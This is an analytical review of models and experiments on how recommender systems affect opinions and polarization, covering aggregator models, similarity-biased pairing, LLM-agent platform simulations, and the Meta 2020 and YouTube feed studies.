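These weights are illustrative, not measured. A content weight of 0.15 is plausible for one exposure, since the first Groningen experiment implied about 0.2. But one exposure isn't enough to estimate the anchor weight, α, which strongly affects the outcome. With a content weight of 0.15 and α = 0.05, the reader would end up at +0.75 or −0.60. With α = 0.45 or more, she could end up only on the positive side, at +0.45 or below.

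### Clicks against distortion

Rossi and colleagues call the difference between the reader's long-run opinion and her opinion under random articles the opinion distortion. It is γ(1 − 2ε)/(α + γ) in either direction. When +1 leads, the gain in click rate over random articles is

½(1 − 2ε) αx(0)/(α + γ) + ½(1 − 2ε)² γ/(α + γ)

The first term is what the aggregator would gain by matching articles to a reader who stayed at 0.15. The second is what it gains because her opinion moves. In the example these are 0.07 and 0.20, so about three quarters of the extra clicks come from the change in her opinion. If she had stayed at her anchor of 0.30 instead, matching alone would account for half the gain.

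When −1 leads, the first term becomes negative. The aggregator is showing her articles she originally liked less, and it has a net gain only because her preferences have changed.

The aggregator's rule contains no instruction to change anyone's opinion, and it can get stuck showing articles from the side that gets fewer clicks in the long run. When the reader's opinion is −0.30, she clicks on only 35% of +1 articles, so occasional tests make them look like a bad choice, although showing them persistently would eventually raise the click rate from 0.635 to 0.77. A recommender that plans ahead (discussed in a later section) could accept fewer clicks at first to reach that higher rate.

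Raising ε reduces the distortion but also costs clicks:

| ε | Opinion if +1 leads | Click rate | Opinion if −1 leads | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.60 | 0.770 | −0.30 | 0.635 |
| 0.10 | +0.55 | 0.720 | −0.25 | 0.600 |
| 0.25 | +0.40 | 0.600 | −0.10 | 0.525 |
| 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.545 | not possible | – |
| 0.50 | +0.15 | 0.500 | +0.15 | 0.500 |

As ε rises, clicks fall faster than distortion because the larger part of the gain in clicks depends on the square of 1 − 2ε. Halving the distortion in the example requires an ε of 0.275, which removes more than two thirds of the extra clicks when +1 leads. A platform paid by the click therefore has a strong reason to keep ε low.

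Another approach is to write the trade-off into the recommender's objective. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) does this for many connected users with opinions on several topics. The objective rewards recommendations that align with users' opinions and penalizes, among other things, extreme opinions, strong recommendations, and departures from where opinions would settle without the recommender.

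Leaving aside the penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion, their condition for a well-behaved problem with one user and one topic is

w_P + w_D > w_E² / (4 w_X)

where w_E is the weight on engagement, w_P the penalty on extreme opinions, w_D the penalty on departures from the baseline and w_X the penalty on strong recommendations. If the condition fails, the "optimal" policy may make opinions unstable, or there may be no optimal policy at all. With all three penalties at 1, the engagement weight has to stay below about 2.8. Doubling it means quadrupling w_P + w_D if w_X stays the same. Opinions in this model have no upper or lower limit, so the instability can't carry over literally to a scale that ends at +1. Even so, a token penalty added to a strong engagement reward may do very little.

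### A stable population of changing people

A survey may not detect a distortion as large as 0.45. Suppose one reader has an anchor of +0.30 and another has an anchor of −0.30, both with the weights in the example. If early clicks send each reader to the opposite side, the first ends up at −0.30 and the second at +0.30. Both have changed sides, but a survey would show the same two opinions as before.

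*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) studies this effect in a large population. Readers all have the same weights but different anchors, and articles can take any position. The recommender gets a greater reward the closer an article is to the reader's opinion. It tries a random article every T steps and otherwise repeats whichever one has earned the most so far.

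The simplest case has no exploration after the first step, so each reader gets one random article position forever. Let h = α/(α + γ) be the anchor's share of the long-run opinion. The reader ends up at hx(0) + (1 − h)m(0). If anchors and articles both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then

final spread of opinions = σ √(h² + (1 − h)²)

typical individual change = √2 (1 − h) σ

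where "typical" means the root mean square. With no anchor (h = 0), the population's spread stays at σ while the typical person moves by 1.41σ. With h = 0.1, the spread falls only to 0.91σ and the typical change is 1.27σ. With h = 0.5, as for the reader above, both figures are 0.71σ, and a decent survey would detect the narrowing. The effect therefore needs weak anchors.

It also requires articles whose distribution resembles that of the original opinions, which is why the population in this example looks unchanged. The exact result describes an open loop, because a recommender that never explores doesn't learn from anyone's reactions. Lanzetti and colleagues simulated recommenders that do explore. When anchors were weak, the settings with the largest individual changes tended to have the smallest changes in the overall distribution. This pattern faded as the anchor weight rose from 0 to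 0.2.

Repeated surveys of fresh samples can therefore miss large effects on a real platform. A panel that follows the same people, like the VKontakte study, could detect them. It would still need a comparison group, because people also change sides for reasons unrelated to a recommender.

### More than two kinds of article

Rossi and colleagues justify binary articles by pointing to partisan news outlets. Adding moderate articles to their model would not stop the drift to the extremes. Under their click rule, a reader at +0.30 opens 50% of neutral articles, 57.5% of articles at +0.5 and 65% of articles at +1, so an aggregator that tries to maximise clicks would still favour articles at +1.

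In Lanzetti and colleagues' model, the best article for the same reader is at exactly +0.30, which leaves her opinion unchanged. So it matters whether people click most on the strongest articles on their own side or on those closest to their own view. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024) allows graded positions but assumes that neutral content attracts less engagement, so it is closer to the original model.

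*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) combines the two assumptions. Users in the model are more likely to "like" a video that is close to their own opinion, but they watch longest when both the video and their opinion are extreme and on the same side. The model has 500 users, and the recommender scores each stance by the user's own likes and viewing time and by the stance's recent popularity among all users. Davidson and Ye varied the number of stances, spacing them evenly from −1 to +1, and ran 50 simulations for each number.

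When only the two extreme stances were available, likes and viewing time both exceeded 90% of the maximum, and the population split toward the two ends. With three to nine stances, polarization fell. With eleven or more, opinions changed little because the recommender could find content close to each user's initial view.

Variety was only part of the reason polarization fell. One neutral or fairly mild stance usually went viral, and everyone's opinion moved toward it. Popularity had half the weight in these recommendations. When Davidson and Ye reduced that weight in separate simulations with eleven stances, polarization rose, especially in populations that started out mostly neutral. Moderate content helped reduce polarization when the platform showed it to everyone, which is close to removing personalization.

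### Constant weights

The reader gives every article the same weight, regardless of how far it is from her opinion or how many she has already seen. The Groningen and Dutch studies give little support for keeping that weight constant over hundreds of articles.

If the content weight falls to zero with repetition while the anchor keeps pulling, the reader eventually returns to 0.30 whichever side leads. With a tolerance of τ = 1, a reader at 0.30 ignores −1 articles, which are 1.3 away, but still reacts to +1 articles. Early chance clicks could then no longer turn her against the issue, though she could still become more extreme on her own side.

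*On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026) makes the broader criticism that models treating recommendation as a control problem typically leave out how people psychologically process what a platform recommends.

### Unopened articles and other people

Rossi and colleagues call their assumption about headlines conservative, arguing that if readers reacted only to the articles they opened, the bias could only be stronger. Whether they are right depends on what happens to a reader's opinion when she doesn't click. If it doesn't change, the reader in the example ends up at about +0.64 or −0.32, slightly more extreme than before, as they predict.

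*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes instead that the anchor keeps pulling on her opinion when she doesn't click. Under this rule, the same reader ends up at a less extreme position, about +0.58 or −0.11. Either way, selection can no longer be cleanly separated from confirmation bias. With random articles she would now average 0.30 rather than 0.15, because she opens more of the articles that support her opinion.

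The original model also leaves out every other source of information. If half of the reader's news came from a balanced source outside the aggregator, her two long-run opinions would be +0.375 and −0.075. If more than two thirds did, she could no longer end up against the issue. Conversations with other people might have a similar effect. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), the weights on other people and on recommended content add up to a fixed total, so stronger social influence means weaker influence from the recommender.

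But other people are a balanced source only if the recommender hasn't already shifted their opinions. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study a reader who notices that her opinion is drifting and responds by clicking less. Each time her opinion is more than a set distance from her anchor, she divides her probability of clicking by a constant. They prove that if constant clicking would take her past that distance, her click probability falls to zero in the long run, so on her own she returns to her anchor.

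A reader in a social network who stops opening articles doesn't fully return to her starting position, because she still listens to neighbours who read them. Suppose everyone starts at 0 and gives weight 0.4 to their anchor, 0.3 to their neighbours and 0.3 to articles, and the platform always shows articles at +1. Neighbours who open everything settle at +0.43, while a reader who has stopped opening articles ends up at +0.18. The platform in this analysis shows everyone the same position and doesn't learn from their clicks. Only the simulations include a recommender that learns.

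## A platform that pairs people with similar opinions

The aggregator in the last model chose articles for one reader. On a social network, other users write much of what people read, so the selection rule also determines who influences whom. The filter-bubble hypothesis, named after a 2011 book by Eli Pariser, holds that platforms drive people's opinions apart by showing them mostly views like their own. Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, trace the hypothesis to two claims: personalization increases contact between like-minded people, and this contact strengthens their existing opinions. The best-known population model of such a platform uses only the first claim. When two people meet in this model, their opinions stay within the range between their original positions, yet the population can still end up divided.

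### The selection rule

*Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) starts from the tolerance model of Deffuant and colleagues. Two people meet, and if their opinions differ by no more than the tolerance τ, both move to the midpoint. Opinions in this section run from 0 to 1, so a tolerance of 0.35 here is 0.7 on the scale from −1 to +1.

The only new element is the choice of partner. The platform picks person i at random, then picks partner j with probability

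P(i meets j) = dᵢⱼ⁻ˢ / Σₖ dᵢₖ⁻ˢ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between their opinions, s is the similarity bias and the sum covers everyone except i. With s = 0, every partner is equally likely, as in the original model.

Suppose a person has three possible partners, at distances 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4, and s = 1. Their weights are 1/0.05 = 20, 1/0.1 = 10 and 1/0.4 = 2.5, which gives probabilities of about 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. With s = 2, the probabilities are 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01.

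The effect is stronger in a large population, because there is nearly always someone with a very similar opinion. If 500 people have opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and partners are random, someone at 0.5 has 20% of their meetings with people within 0.1 of them. This rises to about 74% with s = 1 and 96% with s = 1.6.

The loop is closed, as it was with the aggregator, but this platform knows everyone's opinion exactly and has nothing to learn from clicks.

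Four people are enough to show how the bias can divide a population. Suppose their opinions start at 0.12, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.78, with a tolerance of 0.35. If the two on the left meet first and then the two on the right, they end at 0.21 and 0.69. That gap of 0.48 exceeds the tolerance, so the two sides can never influence each other again. If the middle two meet first, both move to 0.45. If each then meets the remaining person on their own side, two people end up at 0.285 and two at 0.615. Everyone is now within the tolerance of everyone else, so all four eventually agree on 0.45.

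The bias makes the first sequence more likely. After the platform picks the person at 0.30, random selection would be equally likely to pair them with the neighbour at 0.12 or the one at 0.60. With s = 1.6, the platform is 2.3 times as likely to choose the neighbour at 0.12, whose opinion is closer.

### What the simulations found

Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 people with opinions drawn evenly from the whole scale and averaged the results over 85 runs. The journal version, *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (2019), averages 100 runs and reports the same thresholds.

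To stop a few stragglers from counting as a full cluster, they calculate an effective number of clusters, (Σc)²/Σc², where c is the size of each cluster. Two groups of 250 count as 2, while groups of 450 and 50 count as 1.22. An average of 1.5 across runs may mean that half the runs ended in agreement and half in an even split.

| Tolerance | Without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | two clusters | moves toward three as s rises |
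| 0.32 | one cluster | starts to split before s = 1, nearly two clusters at s = 1.6 |
| 0.35 | one cluster | starts to split at s of about 1.3 |
| 1.00 | one cluster | one cluster, but much later |

Every run with a tolerance above 0.4 ended with one cluster. Populations split more easily when they were small or began with a gap in the middle of the scale.

The paper's titles use "polarization" in a relative sense, since people's final opinions were further apart on average with the bias than without it. Sîrbu and colleagues prove that every meeting that changes opinions reduces the total distance between opinions in the population. The population therefore always ends closer together than it began, and the platform only prevents it from coming closer still. The model would need some other ingredient to produce a rise in polarization over time, such as many countries have recorded.

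The bias also makes opinions take longer to settle. At a tolerance of 0.4, the settling time grows roughly as exp(s^3.4). On this curve, it is 2.7 times as long at s = 1 as at s = 0, and about 140 times as long at s = 1.6. Settling slows because a meeting reduces the total distance between opinions in proportion to how far apart the two people were, and the bias selects people who were already close. Meetings between people who already agree completely, or who are too far apart to listen, account for little of the delay, since the number of meetings that do change opinions grows almost as fast as the total number.

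### Permanent division and slow agreement

Two clusters can therefore persist for either of two reasons. If the gap between them is wider than the tolerance, no meeting across it has any effect, and the division is permanent. If the gap is narrower, any meeting across it would move the two people's opinions closer, but the platform almost never arranges one.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.32 and two clusters of 250 people are 0.30 apart, with everyone in a cluster holding the same opinion. The formula would divide by zero for two people in the same cluster, so Sîrbu and colleagues treat any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. About one meeting in 3,000 is then between the clusters when s = 1, and about one in 370,000 when s = 1.6. If the clusters are 0.33 apart, meetings between them are about as rare, but they don't change anyone's opinion because the distance exceeds the tolerance.

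At a tolerance of 0.32 and s = 1.1, two clusters coexisted for a while and then merged in some simulation runs, but never merged in others. A survey taken while the clusters coexisted could not have distinguished the two kinds of run.

Removing the bias would quickly unite clusters that are 0.30 apart but would have no effect on clusters that are 0.33 apart. So if an experiment switches off filtering and finds no change in opinions, it has not shown that filtering was harmless, because the clusters may already have been too far apart to reunite.

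Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, stopped their simulations of 250 people after at most 100,000 rounds, compared with 10 million in the original. With s at 1.6 or more, the population still had between ten and seventy clusters, even at high tolerances. At a tolerance of 1, any two people who meet move closer together, so those clusters must be groups that had not finished merging. Yet 100,000 rounds is a long time, since it gives each person about 200,000 meetings, or 55 years of ten a day.

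Two features of the model exaggerate these delays. First, it uses a minimum distance of 0.0001, which Sîrbu and colleagues introduced only to avoid dividing by zero. A real platform is unlikely to distinguish opinions to four decimal places. If the minimum were 0.01, about one meeting in 230 would cross the gap of 0.30 at s = 1.6, rather than one in 370,000. Second, people in the model change their opinions only through meetings. Sîrbu and colleagues note that random changes of opinion can make consensus easier in tolerance models, because such changes occasionally carry someone into a gap.

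### Networks, and a platform that favours contact across groups

In the original model, anyone can meet anyone. Pansanella and colleagues restricted meetings to people connected in a network. They compared the complete network with a random one, in which people had about 25 contacts each, and a scale-free one, in which a few people had very many contacts and the average was about 10. The choice of network made little difference up to s = 1.4. Under stronger bias, the sparser networks had more opinion clusters, and the scale-free one had the most. The scale-free network was also the sparsest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its few highly connected people from the effect of having fewer connections overall.

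When Pansanella and colleagues divided the network into four communities, with more connections inside than between them, a very strong bias produced fewer opinion clusters than it did in the undivided network. This happened when initial opinions were spread evenly across the whole population, and there was even less fragmentation when members of each community started with similar opinions. But communities whose opinions started further apart than the tolerance never merged, and strong bias split some of them internally.

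Starting conditions taken from real users can reverse the result. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds mass media and individual tolerances to the model and runs it on a Twitter network of Italians who argued about footballers taking the knee during Euro 2020. In these simulations, the similarity bias reduced polarization.

A platform could instead favour contact between people who differ. Blex and Yasseri (2020), in *Positive algorithmic bias cannot stop fragmentation in homophilic networks*, argue that this would fail. Their model has two fixed types of people, who keep forming new links and losing old ones. The larger the share of a person's links that go to the other type, the more likely their next link is to go to their own type. The platform can replace links within a type with links across types. Blex and Yasseri conclude that links across types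 disappear in the long run, however many links the platform replaces.

The rule as written doesn't lead to complete separation. Let x be the share of links that cross between types, and suppose the chance of choosing one's own type is √x, which satisfies all the paper's conditions. When a quarter of existing links cross, half of new links do, so x rises. If both kinds of link last equally long, x settles at about 0.38, even without any help from the platform. Complete separation would require the preference for one's own type to stay strong as links to the other type disappear, but under this rule it weakens. Even a valid version of the result would not be evidence about persuasion, because red people in this model never become green, whoever they meet.

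### The same filter under other update rules

Keijzer and Mäs compare two families of models in which the same filter has opposite effects.

In reinforcement models, people exchange arguments rather than positions. Suppose two supporters of the bus lane each know two arguments for it and one against. They have the argument against and one argument for in common. After a conversation, each knows three arguments for and one against. If opinion is the share of known arguments that are favourable, both opinions have risen from 0.67 to 0.75, although neither person met anyone more extreme. A platform that pairs similar people makes such conversations more common, so opinions move toward both ends of the scale. This movement is the second claim of the filter-bubble hypothesis, and the similarity-bias model does not produce it.

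In rejection models, people move toward others whose opinions are fairly close to theirs and away from those whose opinions are very distant. With the formula used in the Dutch Facebook study and k = 1.25, people with opinions of 0.05 and 0.95 push each other further apart, while people at 0.05 and 0.40 move closer. A platform that pairs similar people prevents the first kind of interaction but still allows the second. Even extremists then gradually move toward slightly more moderate partners, so personalization reduces polarization.

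Keijzer and Mäs thought in 2022 that the evidence did not show which of these rules was right. The Dutch Facebook study, which they published with Andreas Flache as *Polarization on Social Media*, has since made rejection look less important, but it doesn't establish reinforcement. The research on exchanging arguments comes mainly from offline discussions, and a short post may not contain an argument.

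Keijzer and Mäs also warn that a weak filter may have a strong effect. Homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, may already be close to a threshold, and a small addition could then tip the whole population. Such an addition could matter even if it is smaller than the effect of users' own choices, as it was in the research on Facebook's algorithm and contact between like-minded users that defenders of platforms often cite. The similarity-bias model has a threshold of this kind. At a tolerance of 0.35, the population still reaches consensus under a moderate bias and starts to split only when the bias reaches about 1.3. Nobody has measured the bias or the tolerance on a real platform well enough to tell which side of the threshold the platform is on.

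### Too much contact instead of too little

In Petter Törnberg's *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), division comes from contact with people outside one's own locality. Affective polarization is hostility between political camps, not the distance between their opinions. Törnberg attributes it to sorting, in which differences that once cut across each other come to line up with party.

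Sorting can only occur when people have opinions on more than one issue. Suppose a town splits evenly over a bus lane and evenly over a new stadium. If the two opinions are unrelated, a quarter of all pairs of residents disagree about both. If everyone who wants the lane opposes the stadium, and everyone who opposes the lane wants the stadium, half of all pairs disagree about both and the other half agree about both. A poll on either question would give the same result in both cases. The similarity-bias model can't represent sorting because each person in it has only one opinion.

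Törnberg extends Robert Axelrod's model, in which each person has several traits. The more traits two people share, the more likely they are to interact, and when they do, one copies a trait from the other. *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) explains that the extension adds long-distance interactions to those between neighbours. With only local contact, each place develops its own mixture of traits, and its conflicts cut across party lines. Törnberg's example, quoted in India Education Diary's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*, is a Mississippi Republican who may have more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Long-distance contact removes these regional differences and aligns traits with party across the whole country, even though every interaction still makes two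 people more alike.

Törnberg presents this as the reverse of the echo chamber, but in both accounts people prefer to interact with those who resemble them. In his model, long-distance contact gives them a much larger population to choose from. They can become divided without being isolated, so a platform that merely connected strangers, with no filter, could still divide them.

Counting contacts across party lines is therefore a poor way to distinguish between the accounts. *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, by Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark, also criticizes earlier studies of echo chambers for not separating friendly from hostile interactions. An insult and a sympathetic reply both count as contact, but only the sympathetic reply is likely to bring people closer.

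### Simulated users driven by language models

All these models represent each person with a formula. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used a language model instead, GPT-4o-mini in the main runs. They built 500 personas from an American election survey, with ages, incomes, religions and party loyalties, and had the language model write a biography for each. At every step, a randomly selected user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The language model made these decisions based on the user's biography and the posts they were shown.

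After 10,000 steps, the users had sorted themselves by party. Larooij and Törnberg measure this with the E–I index, which is the number of follows across party lines minus the number within parties, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so about 8% of follows crossed party lines.

Larooij and Törnberg's claim that this happened without a recommendation algorithm isn't quite true of the basic platform, where each timeline had five posts from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from strangers. A variant that showed the strangers' posts in reverse chronological order is better evidence. The largest following fell from about 203 accounts to 56, but users followed their own party as much as before, and the link between strong partisanship and influence became stronger.

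Showing users more posts from the other party hardly changed anything either. In the similarity-bias model, this would have been the remedy, because anyone a person meets influences them if their opinions are within the tolerance. Here users could see an opposing post and ignore it. The most successful of the six changes, promoting posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning, moved the index to −0.74, meaning about 13% of follows crossed party lines. One of the five unmodified runs also reached that value.

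The simulation shows division in who follows whom, but it has no update rule for opinions, so it can't show that anyone's views moved apart. It also depends on a language model playing a Republican or a Democrat to follow and repost as a real partisan would, which is hard to check. If the model plays a caricature, partisan networks will appear on any platform. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models are black boxes with possible biases. They found the same general pattern with two other language models, but models trained on similar text may share the same stereotypes. Some of that text also comes from people who were already using ranked feeds, so the simulation could reproduce habits they picked up from an algorithm, even though it has none itself.

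*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses such simulations more narrowly, to compare several changes to a feed before testing any on people, since studies with browser extensions are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. A simulation can be useful for this even if its numbers are wrong, as long as it ranks the changes in roughly the right order.

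## Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube feeds

In the autumn of 2020, researchers changed the selection rule on Facebook and Instagram and then surveyed users. Their project, the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, was a collaboration between a group of academics and Meta, which owns both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that invitations appeared at the top of people's feeds and that 193,880 Facebook users agreed to take part. The academics took no money from Meta, and Meta couldn't block any of the results. Iyer quotes an outside observer, Michael Wagner, who judged the research rigorous but thought Meta had limited the research's independence by setting the agenda.

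### Three changes to the feed

Three of the experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December, with the election in the middle. In each, a control group kept the ordinary ranked feed.

A team led by Andrew Guess gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and used some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube. On Facebook, the share of uncivil content in their feeds fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) reports that they also saw more political content and more posts from moderate friends.

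In a second experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed every reshared post from the feed. According to the science news service Scimex, this cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%.

The third experiment is the closest to a test of the filter-bubble models. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) used Facebook's own estimates of users' political leanings to identify the friends, groups and pages on each participant's own side. For the treatment group, drawn from 23,377 participants, they ranked all posts from these sources lower in the feed, including posts unrelated to politics. A typical participant in the control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, out of 267, compared with 92 out of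 255 in the treatment group. Posts from sources with no clear leaning made up much of the difference, and posts from the other side made up less.

The last column of the table below is a rough summary of each feed's balance, with a like-minded source counted as +1, an opposing ("cross-cutting") source as −1 and anything else as 0.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Average position |
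|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | 0.330 |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 0.314 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 0.294 |
| Like-minded sources pushed down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 0.083 |

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on polarization, though people without reshares knew less about the news. For affective polarization, the 95% confidence intervals extended about 0.03 standard deviations either side of the estimates. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, including ideological extremity, positions on issues and belief in false claims. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and a further analysis ruled out effects larger than about 0.1. The eighth estimate, for how consistently people favoured their own side's candidates, was less precise. It was an increase of 0.056, with bounds of 0.001 and 0.111, so if anything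 the treated group became slightly more partisan. None of 272 comparisons between subgroups was significant after correction for the number of tests.

The treated participants partly compensated for seeing fewer like-minded posts. They were more likely to react to each one they did see, and less likely to react to each cross-cutting post.

These experiments mostly changed whose posts people saw or how posts reached them. Downranking like-minded sources reduced uncivil content only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what participants saw. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) targeted hostile posts on X directly and found an effect on affective polarization. The experiment in the next section suggests another reason for the earlier null results.

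### Which content weights the null rules out

A null result constrains a model's parameters only if the treatment changed one of the model's inputs. In an averaging model, that input is the average position of the messages, and the first two experiments barely changed it. Removing reshares shifted it by 0.016, and the chronological feed shifted it by 0.036. Even a reader who fully adopted the feed's average position would have moved by no more than these amounts, so the two null results provide almost no evidence about content weights.

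The third experiment moved the average by 0.247, which is enough for a calculation. What follows is an illustration, not an estimate from the study. Suppose each reader follows the anchored rule once a day, with the day's average position as the message, and +1 stands for the extreme of the reader's own side. The two groups start alike, so their initial opinions cancel. After t days, the gap between them is

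gap = 0.247 × γ/(α + γ) × [1 − (1 − α − γ)ᵗ]

Each attitude score in the study is the average of answers from two surveys, in weeks 6 to 8 and weeks 11 to 13, so t is about 65. If we also assume that opinions have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to +1, the limit of 0.1 standard deviations is a gap of 0.05.

| Content weight per day (γ) | Anchor weight (α) | Gap after 65 days, in standard deviations | Visible? |
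|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.03 | no |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.24 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.49 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | yes |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.08 | no |

Without an anchor, any daily weight above about 0.0035 would have produced a detectable effect. The first Groningen experiment implied a weight of about 0.2 for a single message, and these participants saw more than 250 posts a day. The data are therefore very hard to reconcile with plain averaging that uses a constant laboratory weight and treats Facebook as the only source of information.

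The last two rows are the more awkward ones for anyone hoping to measure γ. One content weight is ten times the other, yet the gaps are the same, because the anchor is five times the content weight in both. Once the anchor is about four times as strong as the content, no content weight produces a visible gap, however long the experiment runs. (If opinions have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the anchor has to be about nine times as strong.)

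Other sources of information also shrink the gap between the groups. If Facebook supplies a share f of what a reader takes in and the rest is the same for both groups, the gap shrinks to f times its size. If f is below a fifth, the experiment could not have detected the gap produced by any combination of weights in this model. A share that low is plausible. For the median American user, only about 7% of what Facebook showed was about politics, and Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the feed is a small part of most people's information.

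The news reader in the aggregator model, whose anchor and content weights are equal, would have shown a gap of about 0.25 standard deviations if Facebook were her only source. The gap would have been too small to detect only if Facebook supplied less than about two fifths of her reading. The null result therefore doesn't refute the model, but it suggests that the example weights are too high for a typical Facebook user.

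All of this assumes that each post has the same political position as its source. A like-minded friend's holiday photographs therefore count as +1, which overstates how much political content the treatment changed and makes the null result look more informative than it is.

### A copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video platform so that they wouldn't need an existing one to cooperate. It looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Participants watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. A random half of the participants got balanced recommendations, with two videos from each side. The others got slanted recommendations, with three videos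 on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the opposing side. Participants with a clear position always started with a video they agreed with, while moderates started with a random one.

Three such studies recruited 7,851 people, of whom 6,044 remained in the analysis. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched, raising the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowering it among conservatives' choices by 12 points.

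Policy attitudes, on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly changed. The studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and found no effect in most comparisons. The two exceptions were in the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. In the first study, the 95% interval for the effect on conservatives went no higher than 0.04.

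The same arithmetic as before shows how weak the treatment was. If liberal videos are scored −1 and conservative ones +1, the change of 12 percentage points in conservatives' choices moves their average video by 0.24, and a participant chose at most four videos. Under plain averaging, an effect on conservatives would have been detectable only if the content weight per video was above a threshold of 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the study. For liberals, whose choices changed half as much, the threshold was 0.10 to 0.24. A weight of 0.02 would have shifted conservatives by less than 0.01 on the index, far too little to detect, but if they kept watching, a hundred videos at that weight would shift them by 0.10.

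Liu and colleagues answer that their design could detect persuasion, because the randomly assigned opening video did affect moderates. Those who began with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who began with a liberal one. This is reasonable evidence that the measurements could pick up persuasion, but weaker evidence that the recommendations were slanted enough to cause it. Swapping the opening video changes one message by 2, while the slanted recommendations changed each of four messages by at most 0.24.

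Moderates who received slanted recommendations went on to choose more videos from the side they had started on. When the recommendations were balanced, the opening video had no discernible effect on moderates' later choices or attitudes. This looks like a small version of the aggregator that locks onto a reader's first clicks, although here the experimenters chose the first video.

A fourth study, with 1,032 people, tested the "rabbit hole", the claim that YouTube leads viewers to steadily more extreme videos. Each person watched a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage, which either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increase made no detectable difference. Such increases also seem to be uncommon on YouTube. Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations on average.

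Unlike YouTube, their site did not use a viewer's history to personalize recommendations. Liu and colleagues cite two audits with automated accounts that give some idea of what this leaves out. In one, by Haroon and others, recommendations became slightly more extreme as an account kept following them. In the other, by Hosseinmardi and others, an extremist history soon stopped affecting YouTube's recommendations once the account switched to moderate videos. If that holds generally, an early lead is easier to reverse on YouTube than in the aggregator model. Haroon's group also ran a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges made their news more balanced, again with no detectable effect on attitudes.

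### Meta's emergency changes

The sharpest dispute over the 2020 experiments is about the control group. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to slow the spread of claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election, during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation.

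Guess's team had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and it applied throughout the experiment, then without them the ranked feed would still have had about 22% less, a little over half the original difference. This calculation is rough because the drop began partway through the experiment and the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge of election rumours may have distorted their estimate.

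The original paper's answer is a general caveat that the results might have been different if the comparison had been another ranking system. The caveat is true, but readers couldn't learn from it that the ranking system had changed during the study. Researchers often announce their analyses in advance, but platforms don't do this with ranking changes, and the timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public. Meta has cited the study in its defence, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*.

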